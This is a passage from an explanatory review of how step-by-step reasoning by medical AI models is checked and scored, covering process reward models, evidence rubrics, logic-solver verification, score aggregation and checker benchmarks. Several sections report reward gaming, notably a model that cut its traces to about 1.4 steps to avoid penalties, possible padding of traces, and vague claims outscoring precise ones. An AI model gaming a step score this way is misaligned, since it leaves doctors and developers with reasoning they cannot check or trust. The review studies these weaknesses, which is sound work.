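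Med-PRM, which is based on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, learned to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would mark a reasoning step right or wrong. The training data started from about 11,700 exam-style questions, with 16 model-written solutions to each. For each question, a search program fetched 100 passages from each of four collections (clinical guidelines, textbooks, the reference work StatPearls, and material on rare diseases) and kept the 32 most relevant. Gemini then received the passages, the question, the correct answer and a solution, and labeled each step. The labels cost about $20. In use, Med-PRM gets the passages but not the correct answer.

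One solution in the study attributed excess fluid around a pregnant woman's fetus to a blockage in the fetus's urethra. A retrieved passage stated that such a blockage leads to too little fluid. Med-PRM scored the first four steps high and the fifth, which contained the mistake, much lower. A conventional reward model without the passage scored the fifth step fairly high.

To test Med-PRM more broadly, Yun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 solutions to each question in seven text-only benchmarks. Choosing the most common answer gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, while choosing the answer from the solution that Med-PRM scored highest gave 72.4%. Two reward models with conventional automatic labels did worse than choosing the most common answer, at 67.5% and 69.0%. The new labels account for part of the improvement, since a version of Med-PRM without documents also beat the conventional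 models.

Accuracy is only indirect evidence that the step scores are right. For a direct test, two senior medical students and a physician judged 180 steps. On easy questions, their judgments correlated about equally well with the new labels (0.74, where 1 is perfect) and with one kind of automatic label (0.70). On hard questions, the correlation was 0.71 with the new labels but fell to 0.31 with the automatic ones.

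This is encouraging, but the 180 steps came from only six questions. The labels also came from a judge that had the correct answer, which no checker will have for a new patient. Yun and colleagues told the judge to fail any explanation that didn't match that answer, so it could have failed a sound argument for a different diagnosis. Separately, Zheng and colleagues ran the finished model on MedPRMBench to study how many errors it misses.

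Med-PRM would probably pass S5, because medical references describe an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and a high BNP as typical of heart failure. But it can't take the X-ray as input, and its training allowed only about 1,000 tokens for the question and reasoning, far less than a full patient record contains.

Developers can also use these scores for training, where scoring mistakes would matter more. In *MAPLE*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a new question many times, used Med-PRM's step scores to pick the most credible answer, and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. Accuracy on the MedQA exam questions rose from 71.4% with Med-PRM alone to 73.0%. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so a solution with bad steps got the same reward as one with good steps if both reached the chosen answer.

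### Scoring how the model uses evidence

A checker can also assess whether the model handled evidence as a careful doctor would. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) based their rubric on the five stages of evidence-based medicine. They started with 26 yes-or-no checks designed with clinicians, then used a language model to merge checks that overlapped, drop those that nearly every step passed or nearly every step failed, and rewrite those that rarely applied. This left 15 checks, three for each stage, and a medical expert made the final edits.

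The checks depend on what the model is doing. Its first step has to pass the "ask" checks, and a step that searches for information has to pass the "acquire" checks. Once search results arrive, the "appraise" and "apply" checks begin, and the final answer has to pass the "assess" checks. These are the average scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, before and after training with the rubric:

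| Stage | What the checks look for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A specific clinical question and the patient details that decide it | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Acquire | A search aimed at a stated gap in knowledge | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Appraise | Claims that match the cited passages, and a warning when passages conflict or fall short | 26.1 | 48.5 |
| Apply | Evidence that fits this patient and helps rule out alternatives | 23.3 | 41.4 |
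| Assess | Stated uncertainty, a second look at the first guess, and trade-offs | 9.0 | 19.1 |

In one question, a 12-year-old with leprosy had four numb patches of skin. The trained model applied the rule that six or more patches require three drugs and fewer require two, so it chose two. The untrained model chose the three-drug treatment meant for adults with more extensive disease.

Higher rubric scores are unsurprising, because the training rewarded the model for passing these checks. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the training helped. Across seven text-only benchmarks, the model averaged 52.5% with a search tool and no extra training, 56.5% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 61.2% after training that also rewarded good reasoning steps. But more than half of the last gain came from one benchmark of medical calculations, so it is weaker evidence of better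 diagnosis than it appears.

The rubric's main weakness is that most of its checks test whether the model makes an explicit statement, and only one directly tests whether the cited passages support the model's claims. To pass the check on premature conclusions, a model has to name a tempting wrong answer and then reject it, so a model that reasons correctly from the start fails. This may be one reason for the low "assess" scores, including 14.6 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to satisfy the rubric while still making unsupported claims.

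S6 would fail the check on ruling out alternatives because it cites nothing, even though many doctors would accept it. To pass, the model would have to cite evidence on how often pneumonia fails to show on an early X-ray. A reader could then see how weak the argument is. The rubric helps get the evidence stated, but someone still has to judge whether it is strong enough.

### Testing the logic with a solver

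*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict standard, which requires the findings to *entail* the diagnosis, meaning that they make it certain. Its checker works on chest X-ray reports written by a vision-language model. Each report has two parts, the findings and the "impression", which gives the diagnoses.

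1. In advance, GPT-5.2 turns clinical guidelines into logical rules, and clinicians audit and correct them.
2. A smaller language model converts the findings into a fixed list of true or false statements, such as "costophrenic angle blunted: true". Anything that the report denies, leaves vague or doesn't mention counts as false.
3. A program picks out the diagnoses that the impression claims.
4. For each possible diagnosis, a logic solver called Z3 assumes that the findings and rules hold but the diagnosis is false. If this leads to a contradiction, the findings can't hold without the diagnosis, so they entail it.

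Suppose the solver has the simple rule "if a costophrenic angle is blunted, there is a pleural effusion" and assumes that the invented patient has no effusion. Then neither angle can be blunted. But S2 reports a blunted angle, which contradicts the assumption, so the findings entail an effusion. Assuming that the patient doesn't have heart failure produces no contradiction, because other conditions can cause the same findings.

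There are four possible verdicts:

| | The findings entail the diagnosis | The findings don't entail it |
|---|---|---|
| The model claims it | Supported | Unsupported |
| The model doesn't claim it | Missed | Correctly excluded |

In the invented trace, heart failure is unsupported and pneumonia is correctly excluded. Pleural effusion is missed because the trace includes the blunted angle but not the diagnosis of effusion.

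Two scores summarise the verdicts. Let D be the set of diagnoses that the model claims and E the set that its findings entail.

- Soundness = |E ∩ D| / |D|, the share of claimed diagnoses that the findings entail.
- Completeness = |E ∩ D| / |E|, the share of entailed diagnoses that the model claims.

The only conclusion in the invented trace is heart failure, but its findings entail only an effusion, so it scores 0 on both soundness and completeness. If the model added "right pleural effusion" to its conclusions, soundness would rise to 1/2 and completeness to 1.

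### What the solver found

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of chest X-rays. Their published soundness and completeness values don't follow the paper's formulas. They match a more generous calculation that counts every possible diagnosis, including the many a model rightly left out, and subtracts only the unsupported or missed ones. The columns labelled precision and recall contain the values that the formulas define.

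| Model | Soundness by the formula | Soundness as published | Completeness by the formula | Completeness as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.428 | 0.874 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.785 | 0.981 | 0.711 | 0.972 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.676 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.939 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.618 | 0.964 | 0.429 | 0.922 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.534 | 0.956 | 0.359 | 0.910 |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 0.532 | 0.970 | 0.241 | 0.893 |
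| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 0.475 | 0.956 | 0.200 | 0.839 |

The difference is large. For every 1,000 possible diagnoses, MedGemma-27B made about 88, and its findings didn't entail about 19 of those. The published calculation divides the 19 by all 1,000, but they are more than one in five of the diagnoses a doctor would read. Singh and colleagues suggest a soundness of at least 0.99 for safety-critical use. Qwen3-VL-8B reaches this only by the published calculation, and it left out more than half of the diagnoses that its findings entailed. All seven models are fairly small and open, and today's leading models may do better.

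The solver can also filter out every diagnosis the findings don't entail. Singh and colleagues tried this on the two collections with labelled diagnoses, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, and compared the remaining diagnoses with the labels. On CheXpert, filtering raised MedGemma-27B's published soundness from 0.930 to 0.960 but lowered recall, the share of labelled diseases that the model diagnosed, by 6 percentage points.

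That trade is worse than it sounds, because the published figures imply that recall was only about 14% before filtering and fell to about 8%. The filter deleted a little over 40% of the model's diagnoses, but the share that were correct stayed at about 30%, so deleting diagnoses at random would have worked almost as well on this dataset. Soundness rose mainly because the model made fewer claims.

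The filter was much more useful on NIH-CXR14. There, the share of MedGemma-27B's diagnoses that were correct rose from about 40% to 58%, while recall fell only from about 39% to 36%. The two collections had separate sets of rules, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the guarantee depends on

The solver's proof covers only the last part of the process. Singh and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the findings, the translation of those findings into logic, and the rules are all correct.

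Suppose the invented patient's costophrenic angle is sharp but the model misreads it as blunted. The solver receives "blunted: true" and marks an effusion as supported. The logic is valid, but the patient has no effusion. The model could also overlook a white patch in the lung. The checker would then record consolidation as false and might list pneumonia as correctly excluded. Singh and colleagues expect a radiologist to check the findings, so someone still has to look at the image.

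The translation may be the most reliable part. Experts in formal verification checked 100 translations and found no errors, though a larger sample could contain some.

Rules are harder to get right. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), language models converted treatment guidelines into logic. An expert in medicine and data science compared 565 of the resulting rules with the original text and found that only 80.1% matched exactly. The system was different and the standard was strict, but the result suggests that the clinicians' audit is essential.

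A rule can also match a guideline and still be too strong. Blunting usually means fluid, but scarring of the lining around the lung can cause it too. The rule "blunting means effusion" treats a likely conclusion as certain. Clinicians made that judgement when they approved the rule, but a reader who sees only the verdict "supported" can't tell that there was any doubt.

### Entailment or the most likely explanation

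This is hard to fix by writing better rules. For heart failure, clinicians could add the rule "an enlarged heart and an effusion mean heart failure", and S5 would pass. But the solver would then also treat heart failure as certain in a patient with an enlarged heart and an effusion caused by cancer. Without the rule, the solver rejects a conclusion that a physician may reasonably draw and that would meet the clinically defensible standard.

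Doctors usually ask which explanation is most likely. One way to calculate this is to multiply the initial odds of a disease by a *likelihood ratio* for each finding. The ratio is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it.

With invented numbers, suppose that 30 of every 100 similar breathless patients have heart failure. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43. If the likelihood ratio is 3 for an enlarged heart and 2 for an effusion, the new odds are

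0.43 × 3 × 2 = 2.6

which is a probability of about 72%. If a BNP of 900 on this admission had a likelihood ratio of 5, the odds would rise to about 13 and the probability to 93%.

The false date in S4 therefore makes heart failure look much more certain than it is. A checker that estimates probabilities could rate S5 as reasonable but weaker than it appears in the trace. The solver would mark heart failure as unsupported whether or not the date was correct, because even a new BNP result doesn't prove it.

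Reliable likelihood ratios don't exist for every finding, and they can differ between groups of patients. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. An enlarged heart and an effusion can both result from kidney failure, for example, so 72% may be too high. Someone also has to decide how likely a diagnosis must be before the step passes. A solver needs no such threshold and always gives the same verdict for the same inputs.

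Strict rules work best when a guideline determines each decision. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses rule-based step checks to train models that assess medical studies for bias, a task with set criteria and decision paths. The trained models scored up to 20% higher than leading models on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and 6.5% higher than models trained with rewards for the final answer alone. Some diagnostic steps are like this. A solver could reliably confirm that a ratio of 0.58 is above the 0.5 limit, or catch a report that lists an effusion as both present and absent.

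For the remaining steps, some systems keep explicit rules but allow for uncertainty. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) gives each finding a degree of truth between 0 and 1, based on how confidently the text states it. "Possible blunting" could count as partly true, whereas Singh and colleagues' checker would probably record it as false. This captures doubt about the finding but not about its cause, and even a clearly blunted angle could have more than one cause.

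Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, label each statement as entailed, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown (which includes missing information). Their system, VerClin, also keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the danger of missing a disease. It ranks each relevant guideline by adding 1, a priority score from 0 (critical) to 3, and an evidence score from 0 (strong) to 2, and lists the lowest totals first. A critical guideline with weak evidence gets 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, so it comes before a low-priority one with strong evidence, which gets 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. In the running case, this could keep pneumonia under consideration even if it is unlikely.

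VerClin scored 50.4 on HealthBench Hard, while the same language model with ordinary document search scored 45.7. The two tied on another benchmark. Fan, Cai and colleagues had refined the rules using failures on the same benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to new cases.

The method in *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) seems closer to how doctors work. Each disease a model proposes comes with a list of obligations, such as checking for key evidence, ordering important tests and ruling out similar diseases. VeriDx marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and it doesn't treat unmentioned evidence as absent. The lists come from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed them.

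Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 complex cases in which information arrived in three stages. With VeriDx, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its final diagnoses and 0.68 for revising diagnoses as new evidence arrived. Without the disease lists, those scores fell to 0.62 and 0.36. Language models both extract the claims and judge the obligations, so an early misreading can affect everything that follows.

For the invented patient, such a list for heart failure might include a current BNP result and a heart ultrasound. If the checker took the date in S4 into account, it would mark both as unresolved. A doctor would find that more useful than "unsupported", because it keeps heart failure as the leading explanation and identifies the tests that could confirm it.

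## Combining step verdicts into a score

Researchers usually combine the step verdicts into one number so that they can rank or train models. Suppose a checker fails only S4, the stale blood test, in the invented trace. The table shows the scores from four common methods, both in this case and when the checker also fails S5 because S5 relies on S4.

| Method | Only S4 fails | S4 and S5 fail | What the number hides |
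|---|---|---|---|
| Average (share of steps that pass) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Which steps failed and how much they mattered |
| Weakest step | 0 | 0 | How many steps failed |
| Position of the first error | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Everything after the first error |
| Weighted average, with S4 and S5 counting three times | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/10 = 0.40 | The judgement behind the weights |

A score of 0.67 could mean that two of the six steps are wrong, or that the first mistake comes in the fourth step.

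### Choosing a method

The average is the simplest method, but *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) points out that it treats every step as equally important. Padding also raises it: four more true steps like "this is a chest X-ray" would take the invented trace from 0.83 to 0.90. Averaging several shares, as RadRScore does, also hides which share was low. (PRMScore, despite its name, grades checkers and not traces.)

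The weakest-step method gives the whole trace the score of its worst step. *AdaRubric* (2026) recommends it for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. However, it penalizes long traces. If each step had an independent 90% chance of passing, a six-step trace would have a 53% chance of having no failed steps, and a 12-step trace only 28%.

Success rates on whole cases can be very low. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on series of brain MRI scans, including 70 cases split into six steps each. The best configuration succeeded on only one of the 70 cases (1.4%). On separate questions with fixed answers, the best accuracy was 41.9%. Because the questions differed, the scoring rule explains only part of the gap.

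Weighting lets important steps count for more, but researchers choose very different weights. *TumorChain* (2026) gives 30% of the score to findings, 30% to impressions and 40% to logical reasoning. *Med-CMR* (2025) gives 40% to visual accuracy, 40% to the final answer, and only 10% each to consistency and coherence. A model could therefore score well on *Med-CMR* with fairly incoherent reasoning. It might be better to weight steps by potential harm, which Zheng and colleagues already use to label steps from "critical" to "minor".

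*NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancers of the upper throat, subtracts two points for a major error and one for a minor error. The score can't fall below zero, so further errors have no effect once an answer reaches it. *NPCBench* partly makes up for this by also reporting error rates separately.

Weights that work for one task may not work for another. In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling*, giving more weight to later steps improved results on four sets of questions about tables by 1.1 to 4.6 points. Wang and colleagues tried the same idea on mathematics problems with images, using step scores to pick the best of eight solutions. This weighting was the worst of five methods, with 39.5% accuracy for one model, compared with 41.7% for the geometric mean and 41.3% for the position of the first error.

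The first-error formula gives a score of 1 to a trace with no errors. A six-step trace whose only error is in the last step also gets 1, because its score is 6/6. In medicine, the last step is often the diagnosis, so a trace can get a perfect score with the wrong diagnosis.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo suggest fixing any weights in advance and publishing the unweighted results beside the weighted ones. With their separate safety flag, the result for the invented trace might be "0.83, with a false date on a key blood test", which would be much more useful to a doctor than any number in the table.

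### Steps that the checker can't check

Suppose the checker has the X-ray but not the patient's record, so it can't check S4. It passes the other five steps. If it leaves S4 out of the calculation, removing the record has raised the score from 83% (5/6) to 100% (5/5), because the only false step no longer counts.

Counting S4 as a failure would give 83%, and giving it half a mark would give 92%. Neither is right in general, since an unchecked step may be true or false. It is better to report both the share of steps the checker could check (five of six, or 83%) and the share of those that passed (five of five, or 100%). If the checker's verdicts are right, the true share of correct steps is either 83% or 100%.

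Without the first figure, a model can score higher by being vague. Wang and colleagues' matching program gives a neutral 0.5 to a claim about an image that it can't interpret, but 0 to a clear claim that matches nothing in the second model's list. "The picture is worrying" would therefore score higher than a correct heart measurement that the second model didn't list.

### Do early errors cause wrong answers?

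The position of the first error matters most if early mistakes lead to later ones. In June 2026, Jung and colleagues studied this in four open vision-language models, using open-ended questions about radiology and pathology images. They defined two measures:

- First Failure Point = k/K, where K is the number of steps and k is the position of the first failed step.
- Failure Accumulation Rate = the number of failed steps after the first failure, divided by the number of all steps after it.

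The invented trace has a First Failure Point of 4/6, or 0.67. Its Failure Accumulation Rate is 0/2 if S5 and S6 pass, and 1/2 if only S5 fails.

Jung and colleagues found that the earlier the first failure came, the more often the final answer was wrong. Traces with wrong answers also had higher Failure Accumulation Rates. In the 300 failed traces they read, failures in the first 40% of a trace usually involved a basic misreading of the image. One model mistook an abdominal CT scan for a chest scan, then named the lung, not the liver, as the largest organ in the picture. Failures in the last 30% were more often a wrong term or an overly vague conclusion, and the reasoning before them was mostly sound.

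Part of this result comes from how Jung and colleagues defined a failed step, though early misreadings may also spoil later steps. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, passes a step if it matches the reference reasoning or contributes to the known answer, and any step that names the right answer counts as contributing. A trace that reaches the right answer therefore has an easy way to get a step passed, which steps towards a wrong answer rarely have. Failed steps and wrong answers would tend to occur together even if early mistakes had no effect on later steps.

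The second half of the rule credits valid reasoning that the reference omits, but it also accepts false support for a correct answer. S5 would pass just because it names heart failure. S4 could also pass, because a high BNP supports heart failure and the judge has no patient record to check the date against.

Jung and colleagues had one medical student judge 355 steps by the same criteria as GPT-5-mini, and the two agreed on 84.8% of them (a kappa of 0.71). This suggests that GPT-5-mini applies the criteria fairly well, but it doesn't test whether the criteria identify false steps.

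A more direct way to study cause is to plant an error and see whether the answer changes. Experiments of this kind on general text problems have given conflicting results. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that changing the result of the first step to a wrong number substantially lowered final accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered a small model's accuracy on school mathematics by 51.7 points, while one in the second step lowered it by 14.6 points, possibly because after the last step the model had no steps left in which to notice the mistake.

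*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 22.5% of late ones, but that task difficulty mattered more than position. A doctor can therefore use a First Failure Point to decide where to start reading, but it isn't good evidence that the first failed step caused the wrong answer.

### Training on the step score

Jung and colleagues used their findings to design a training method called Medical Reasoning-aware Policy Optimization (MRPO). It is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and valid steps, and discourages traces with fewer than four or more than ten steps. When the answer is wrong, it also penalises failed steps, multiplying the penalty for step k of K by

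e^(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

In a six-step trace, the multiplier is 2.72 for the first step, 1.49 for the fourth and 1 for the last. This penalty doesn't apply when the answer is right. The invented trace ends in the right diagnosis, so MRPO would give the model no extra incentive to correct S4.

After training, the share of first failures that came early fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, averaged over four models. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards but no position penalty lowered it to 21.6%, so most of the drop came from rewarding valid steps and right answers. These shares measure where first failures occurred, not how many traces had one. The early, middle and late shares add up to 100%, so a fall in the early share must raise at least one of the others, and the late share rose from 12.3% to 46.5%.

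Answer accuracy improved much less, rising from about 26% to 30% on average across eight benchmarks. The position penalty accounted for only 0.4 to 1.1 points of that gain, depending on the model. If early failures caused most wrong answers, we would expect removing so many of them to raise accuracy more.

One explanation is that a model trained on a score learns whatever raises it, which may not be better reasoning. For example, the judge passes an opening step that correctly names the type of image. Adding three such steps to the start of the invented trace would raise its First Failure Point from 4/6 to 7/9 without correcting any errors. It isn't clear whether MRPO's models padded their traces this way, though at least one wrote longer traces than it did after ordinary training.

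The model clearly gamed a rival method, which applies the same penalty wherever a failure occurs. It shortened its traces to an average of 1.4 steps, since a trace with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail. Such a trace could get a high average score while giving a doctor almost nothing to check.

Jung and colleagues also had two other models repeat the judging. The early share fell from 52.3% to 19.4% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and from 54.8% to 16.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact of one judge, but it was smaller with the new judges (33 and 38 percentage points) than with the judge used in training (45). A new judge that follows the old rule will also have the same gaps, such as the missing patient record.

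A trace with no failed steps could also end in a wrong answer. The models got 1,024 questions right after ordinary training but wrong after MRPO, and the judge found no failed step in 47.6% of those MRPO traces. That is a large share, though some of these answers may have been correct but worded unexpectedly.

The quality of the judge matters more in training than in testing. When Jung and colleagues used Med-PRM, which can't process images, as the judge, training one model with MRPO lowered its accuracy from 26.8% to 24.3%.

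After developers train a model on a step score, a high score mostly shows that the training worked. To learn whether the reasoning improved, someone has to check the steps by a different rule and with evidence the training judge didn't have, which for S4 is the laboratory record.

### Keeping the scores separate

*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) scores four aspects of reasoning separately instead of combining them into a single number. The benchmark has 1,079 images of 24 types, from X-rays to endoscopy, each with one question. The reference reasoning for each question has up to four steps: the type of examination, the key features, the conclusion, and any further analysis, such as treatment.

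- *Correctness* combines precision (the share of the model's steps that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's steps that the model covers) into an F1 score.
- *Efficiency* is the number of correct steps per second.
- *Impact* is the model's accuracy when it reasons step by step, minus its accuracy when it answers directly.
- *Consistency* measures whether the model takes its steps in a similar order on similar tasks. The orders "type, features, diagnosis" and "features, type, diagnosis" score 2/3, because they have at most two steps in the same sequence.

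These are the results for five of the 18 models. All except efficiency and impact are percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct steps per second | Impact (points) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 63.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 0.02 | +3.5 | 76.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 64.0 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 0.30 | −7.9 | 74.8 |
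| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 0.06 | −0.5 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-Med | 36.3 | 26.3 | 30.5 | 0.35 | −0.1 | 72.7 |

GPT-5 had slightly higher precision than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a plain average over the steps it wrote would make it look at least as good. But its recall was much lower because it often skipped the reasoning and only gave the answer. LLaVA-Med had the lowest F1 of all 18 models but the highest efficiency score, because its speed made up for being wrong most of the time. Consistency scores need similar caution, since a model can follow the same order of steps every time and still misread every image.

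Fifteen of the 18 models were less accurate when they reasoned step by step, which fits what Wu and colleagues found on other medical images. Reasoning also took longer. Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B's time per question rose from half a second to 49 seconds, while its accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

Small differences between models probably don't mean much here, because AI models did all the scoring and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor annotator agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have ranked first partly because it helped draft the reference reasoning, although medical experts corrected the drafts. Steps can again go unchecked, because the judge can mark a background step "N/A", and it is unclear from the published precision formula whether such steps count toward the total.

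## Testing the checker

Every score in the previous section depends on the checker's verdicts. If the checker misses S4, the invented trace gets full marks under all four scoring methods. Before anyone relies on a step score, someone has to test the checker on steps whose correct verdicts are known.

### Error recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a checker does. *Error recall* is the share of wrong steps it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct steps it flags as wrong. Suppose S4 is the only wrong step in the invented trace and a checker flags S4 and S6. Its error recall is 1/1 and its false alarm rate is 1/5. A checker can get perfect recall by flagging every step, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, so neither number is very informative alone.

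Researchers can get steps with known verdicts by having physicians label a model's reasoning. The errors found this way are realistic but scarce. Two physicians labelled 202 steps for Yao and colleagues and found 44 that were wrong. If a checker caught 33 of those, its measured recall would be 75%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 61% to 85%. Forty-four errors are also too few to compare one type with another.

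Researchers can instead plant errors in correct reasoning. This lets them make as many errors of each type as they need, and they know where the errors are. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally.

### How MedPRMBench works

MedPRMBench is a large test of this second kind. Zheng and colleagues built it from seven collections of medical questions, keeping only the questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. One collection, based on case reports, came with reasoning written by experts. Language models wrote the reasoning for the other six, and that reasoning had to reach the right answer.

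Language models then rewrote a copy of each trace to include one or more of 14 types of error, such as false medical facts, circular arguments and unnecessary tests. A program compared the two versions to find the steps that had changed. 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the traces and labels, and a second physician checked almost every review. The test has 113,910 step labels across 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted trace. Another 6,870 questions are for training checkers.

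The physicians found mistakes in the supposedly correct reasoning in 12% of their reviews, and in 18% of the reviews where experts had written that reasoning. The second physician corrected the first in 17% of reviews.

One corrupted trace shows why such a test is useful. The patient has an immature teratoma, a tumour containing tissue like that of an embryo. Step 5 reports a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that some tumours release into the blood, although the case contains none. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the invented result, but the trace still ends with the right diagnosis. A doctor who believed step 5 might not order a test that the patient needs.

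### PRMScore

Zheng and colleagues rank checkers by PRMScore, which is the average of two F1 scores. One treats finding wrong steps as the goal, and the other treats recognising correct steps as the goal:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

Suppose 20 of 100 steps are wrong. A checker flags 23 steps, 15 of them wrong and 8 correct, and passes the other 77.

- For wrong steps, precision is 15/23 = 0.652 and recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.652 × 0.75 / (0.652 + 0.75) = 0.698.
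- For correct steps, precision is 72/77 = 0.935 and recall is 72/80 = 0.90, so F1 is 0.917.

PRMScore is the average of 0.698 and 0.917, or 80.7%. That sounds good for a checker that let a quarter of the errors through.

These are the results for some of the checkers. The false alarm rates come from the corrupted traces.

| Checker | PRMScore | Error recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedPRMBench | 86.6% | 75.7% | 4.8% |
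| Qwen3-4B, trained on MedPRMBench | 86.4% | 83.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 82.5% | 30.9% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% | 60.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 20 models that received only instructions, though companies have since released stronger models. The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher because it raised far fewer false alarms, although it caught slightly fewer errors.

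The two trained models have almost the same PRMScore, but the smaller one catches more errors and raises about twice as many false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a wasted review, which PRMScore doesn't measure. Both models estimate the probability that each step is correct, and Zheng and colleagues flagged steps below 50%. Raising this cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

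QwQ-32B has the highest recall in the table because it flags nearly everything. Its PRMScore is barely above the 38.5% that a checker would get by passing every step. Med-PRM, the process reward model that reads medical documents, also flags most of the correct steps. It probably received no documents in this test, because its input followed the format for the newly trained models, which doesn't include any.

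The comparison between the trained models and the others isn't quite fair, because the trained models had learned from errors planted by the same process as those in the test. On two mathematics tests, the trained 8B model's error recall fell to 53% and 25%. The best mathematics checker caught only 32% of the errors in MedPRMBench. A checker's recall on one kind of reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on another.

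### Errors of omission

The trained 8B model's recall varied widely between types of error. These are nine of the 14 types:

| Planted error | Share of wrong steps caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong number or calculation | 97.5% |
| Valid alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Irrelevant detail treated as important | 95.5% |
| Invented finding | 86.4% |
| Important diagnoses left out | 84.9% |
| Mistake about timing or sequence | 73.6% |
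| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Skipped prerequisite | 53.4% |

The checker failed to catch nearly half of the skipped prerequisites and about a third of the missed safety checks. One skipped prerequisite would be recommending a CT scan with contrast dye without first checking the patient's kidney function. A missed safety check might be recommending a high dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin.

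Many of these errors are omissions. Unlike a wrong number, a missing kidney test leaves no sentence in the trace to flag. The checker has to detect that the test should have come first, then flag a later step that depends on it.

The invented trace may also have an omission. It does not include the possibility of a blood clot in the lung, which can cause breathlessness and often leaves the X-ray looking almost normal. A doctor might consider this the trace's most serious fault, even if all six steps were true.

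Omission doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the model caught 85% of the errors that left out important diagnoses but only 67% of the false medical facts. S4 is probably most like the timing errors, and the model missed about a quarter of those.

Training a checker on more examples of a specific error can help it catch that error. Zheng and colleagues trained models with and without examples of missed safety checks, keeping the training sets the same size. The examples raised recall for missed safety checks by 20 points, while the share of correct traces with a false alarm rose by 1.6 points. For skipped prerequisites, recall rose by 7 points. PRMScore rose by only 0.6 points for missed safety checks and didn't change for skipped prerequisites, so anyone who looked only at that score would have overlooked a large improvement in detecting missed safety checks.

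### How realistic the test is

MedPRMBench contains only text, so it can't show whether a checker would catch a mistake in S1, S2 or S3. Its errors are also mostly severe. Zheng and colleagues graded 97% of them "major" or "critical" using a set of rules, although physicians did not independently rate the harm. The nine leading models lost only 1.5 points on average on 700 harder questions, where the errors were less severe and left the answer unchanged.

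Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, though this is hard to settle. A simple program could partly tell wrong steps from correct ones using only the words in a single step, without the question or the rest of the trace. It scored 67.6% on a set in which wrong and correct steps had similar lengths and positions, which suggests that some planted errors can be detected from their wording alone.

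In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged. The trained checker gave the same verdict on about 97% of steps, and on 97% even of those labelled as ignoring the patient's circumstances. A trace often repeats the facts of the case, so the checker may have been comparing steps with each other. But a checker whose verdicts depend so little on the question would probably pass S4, which looks wrong only when compared with the record.

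The trained checker was also not very good at choosing among model-written solutions without planted errors. In five of six comparisons, using its top choice from 64 solutions was less accurate than taking the most common answer. Weighting the vote by its scores improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. These results are only indirect evidence of how well the checker detects natural errors.

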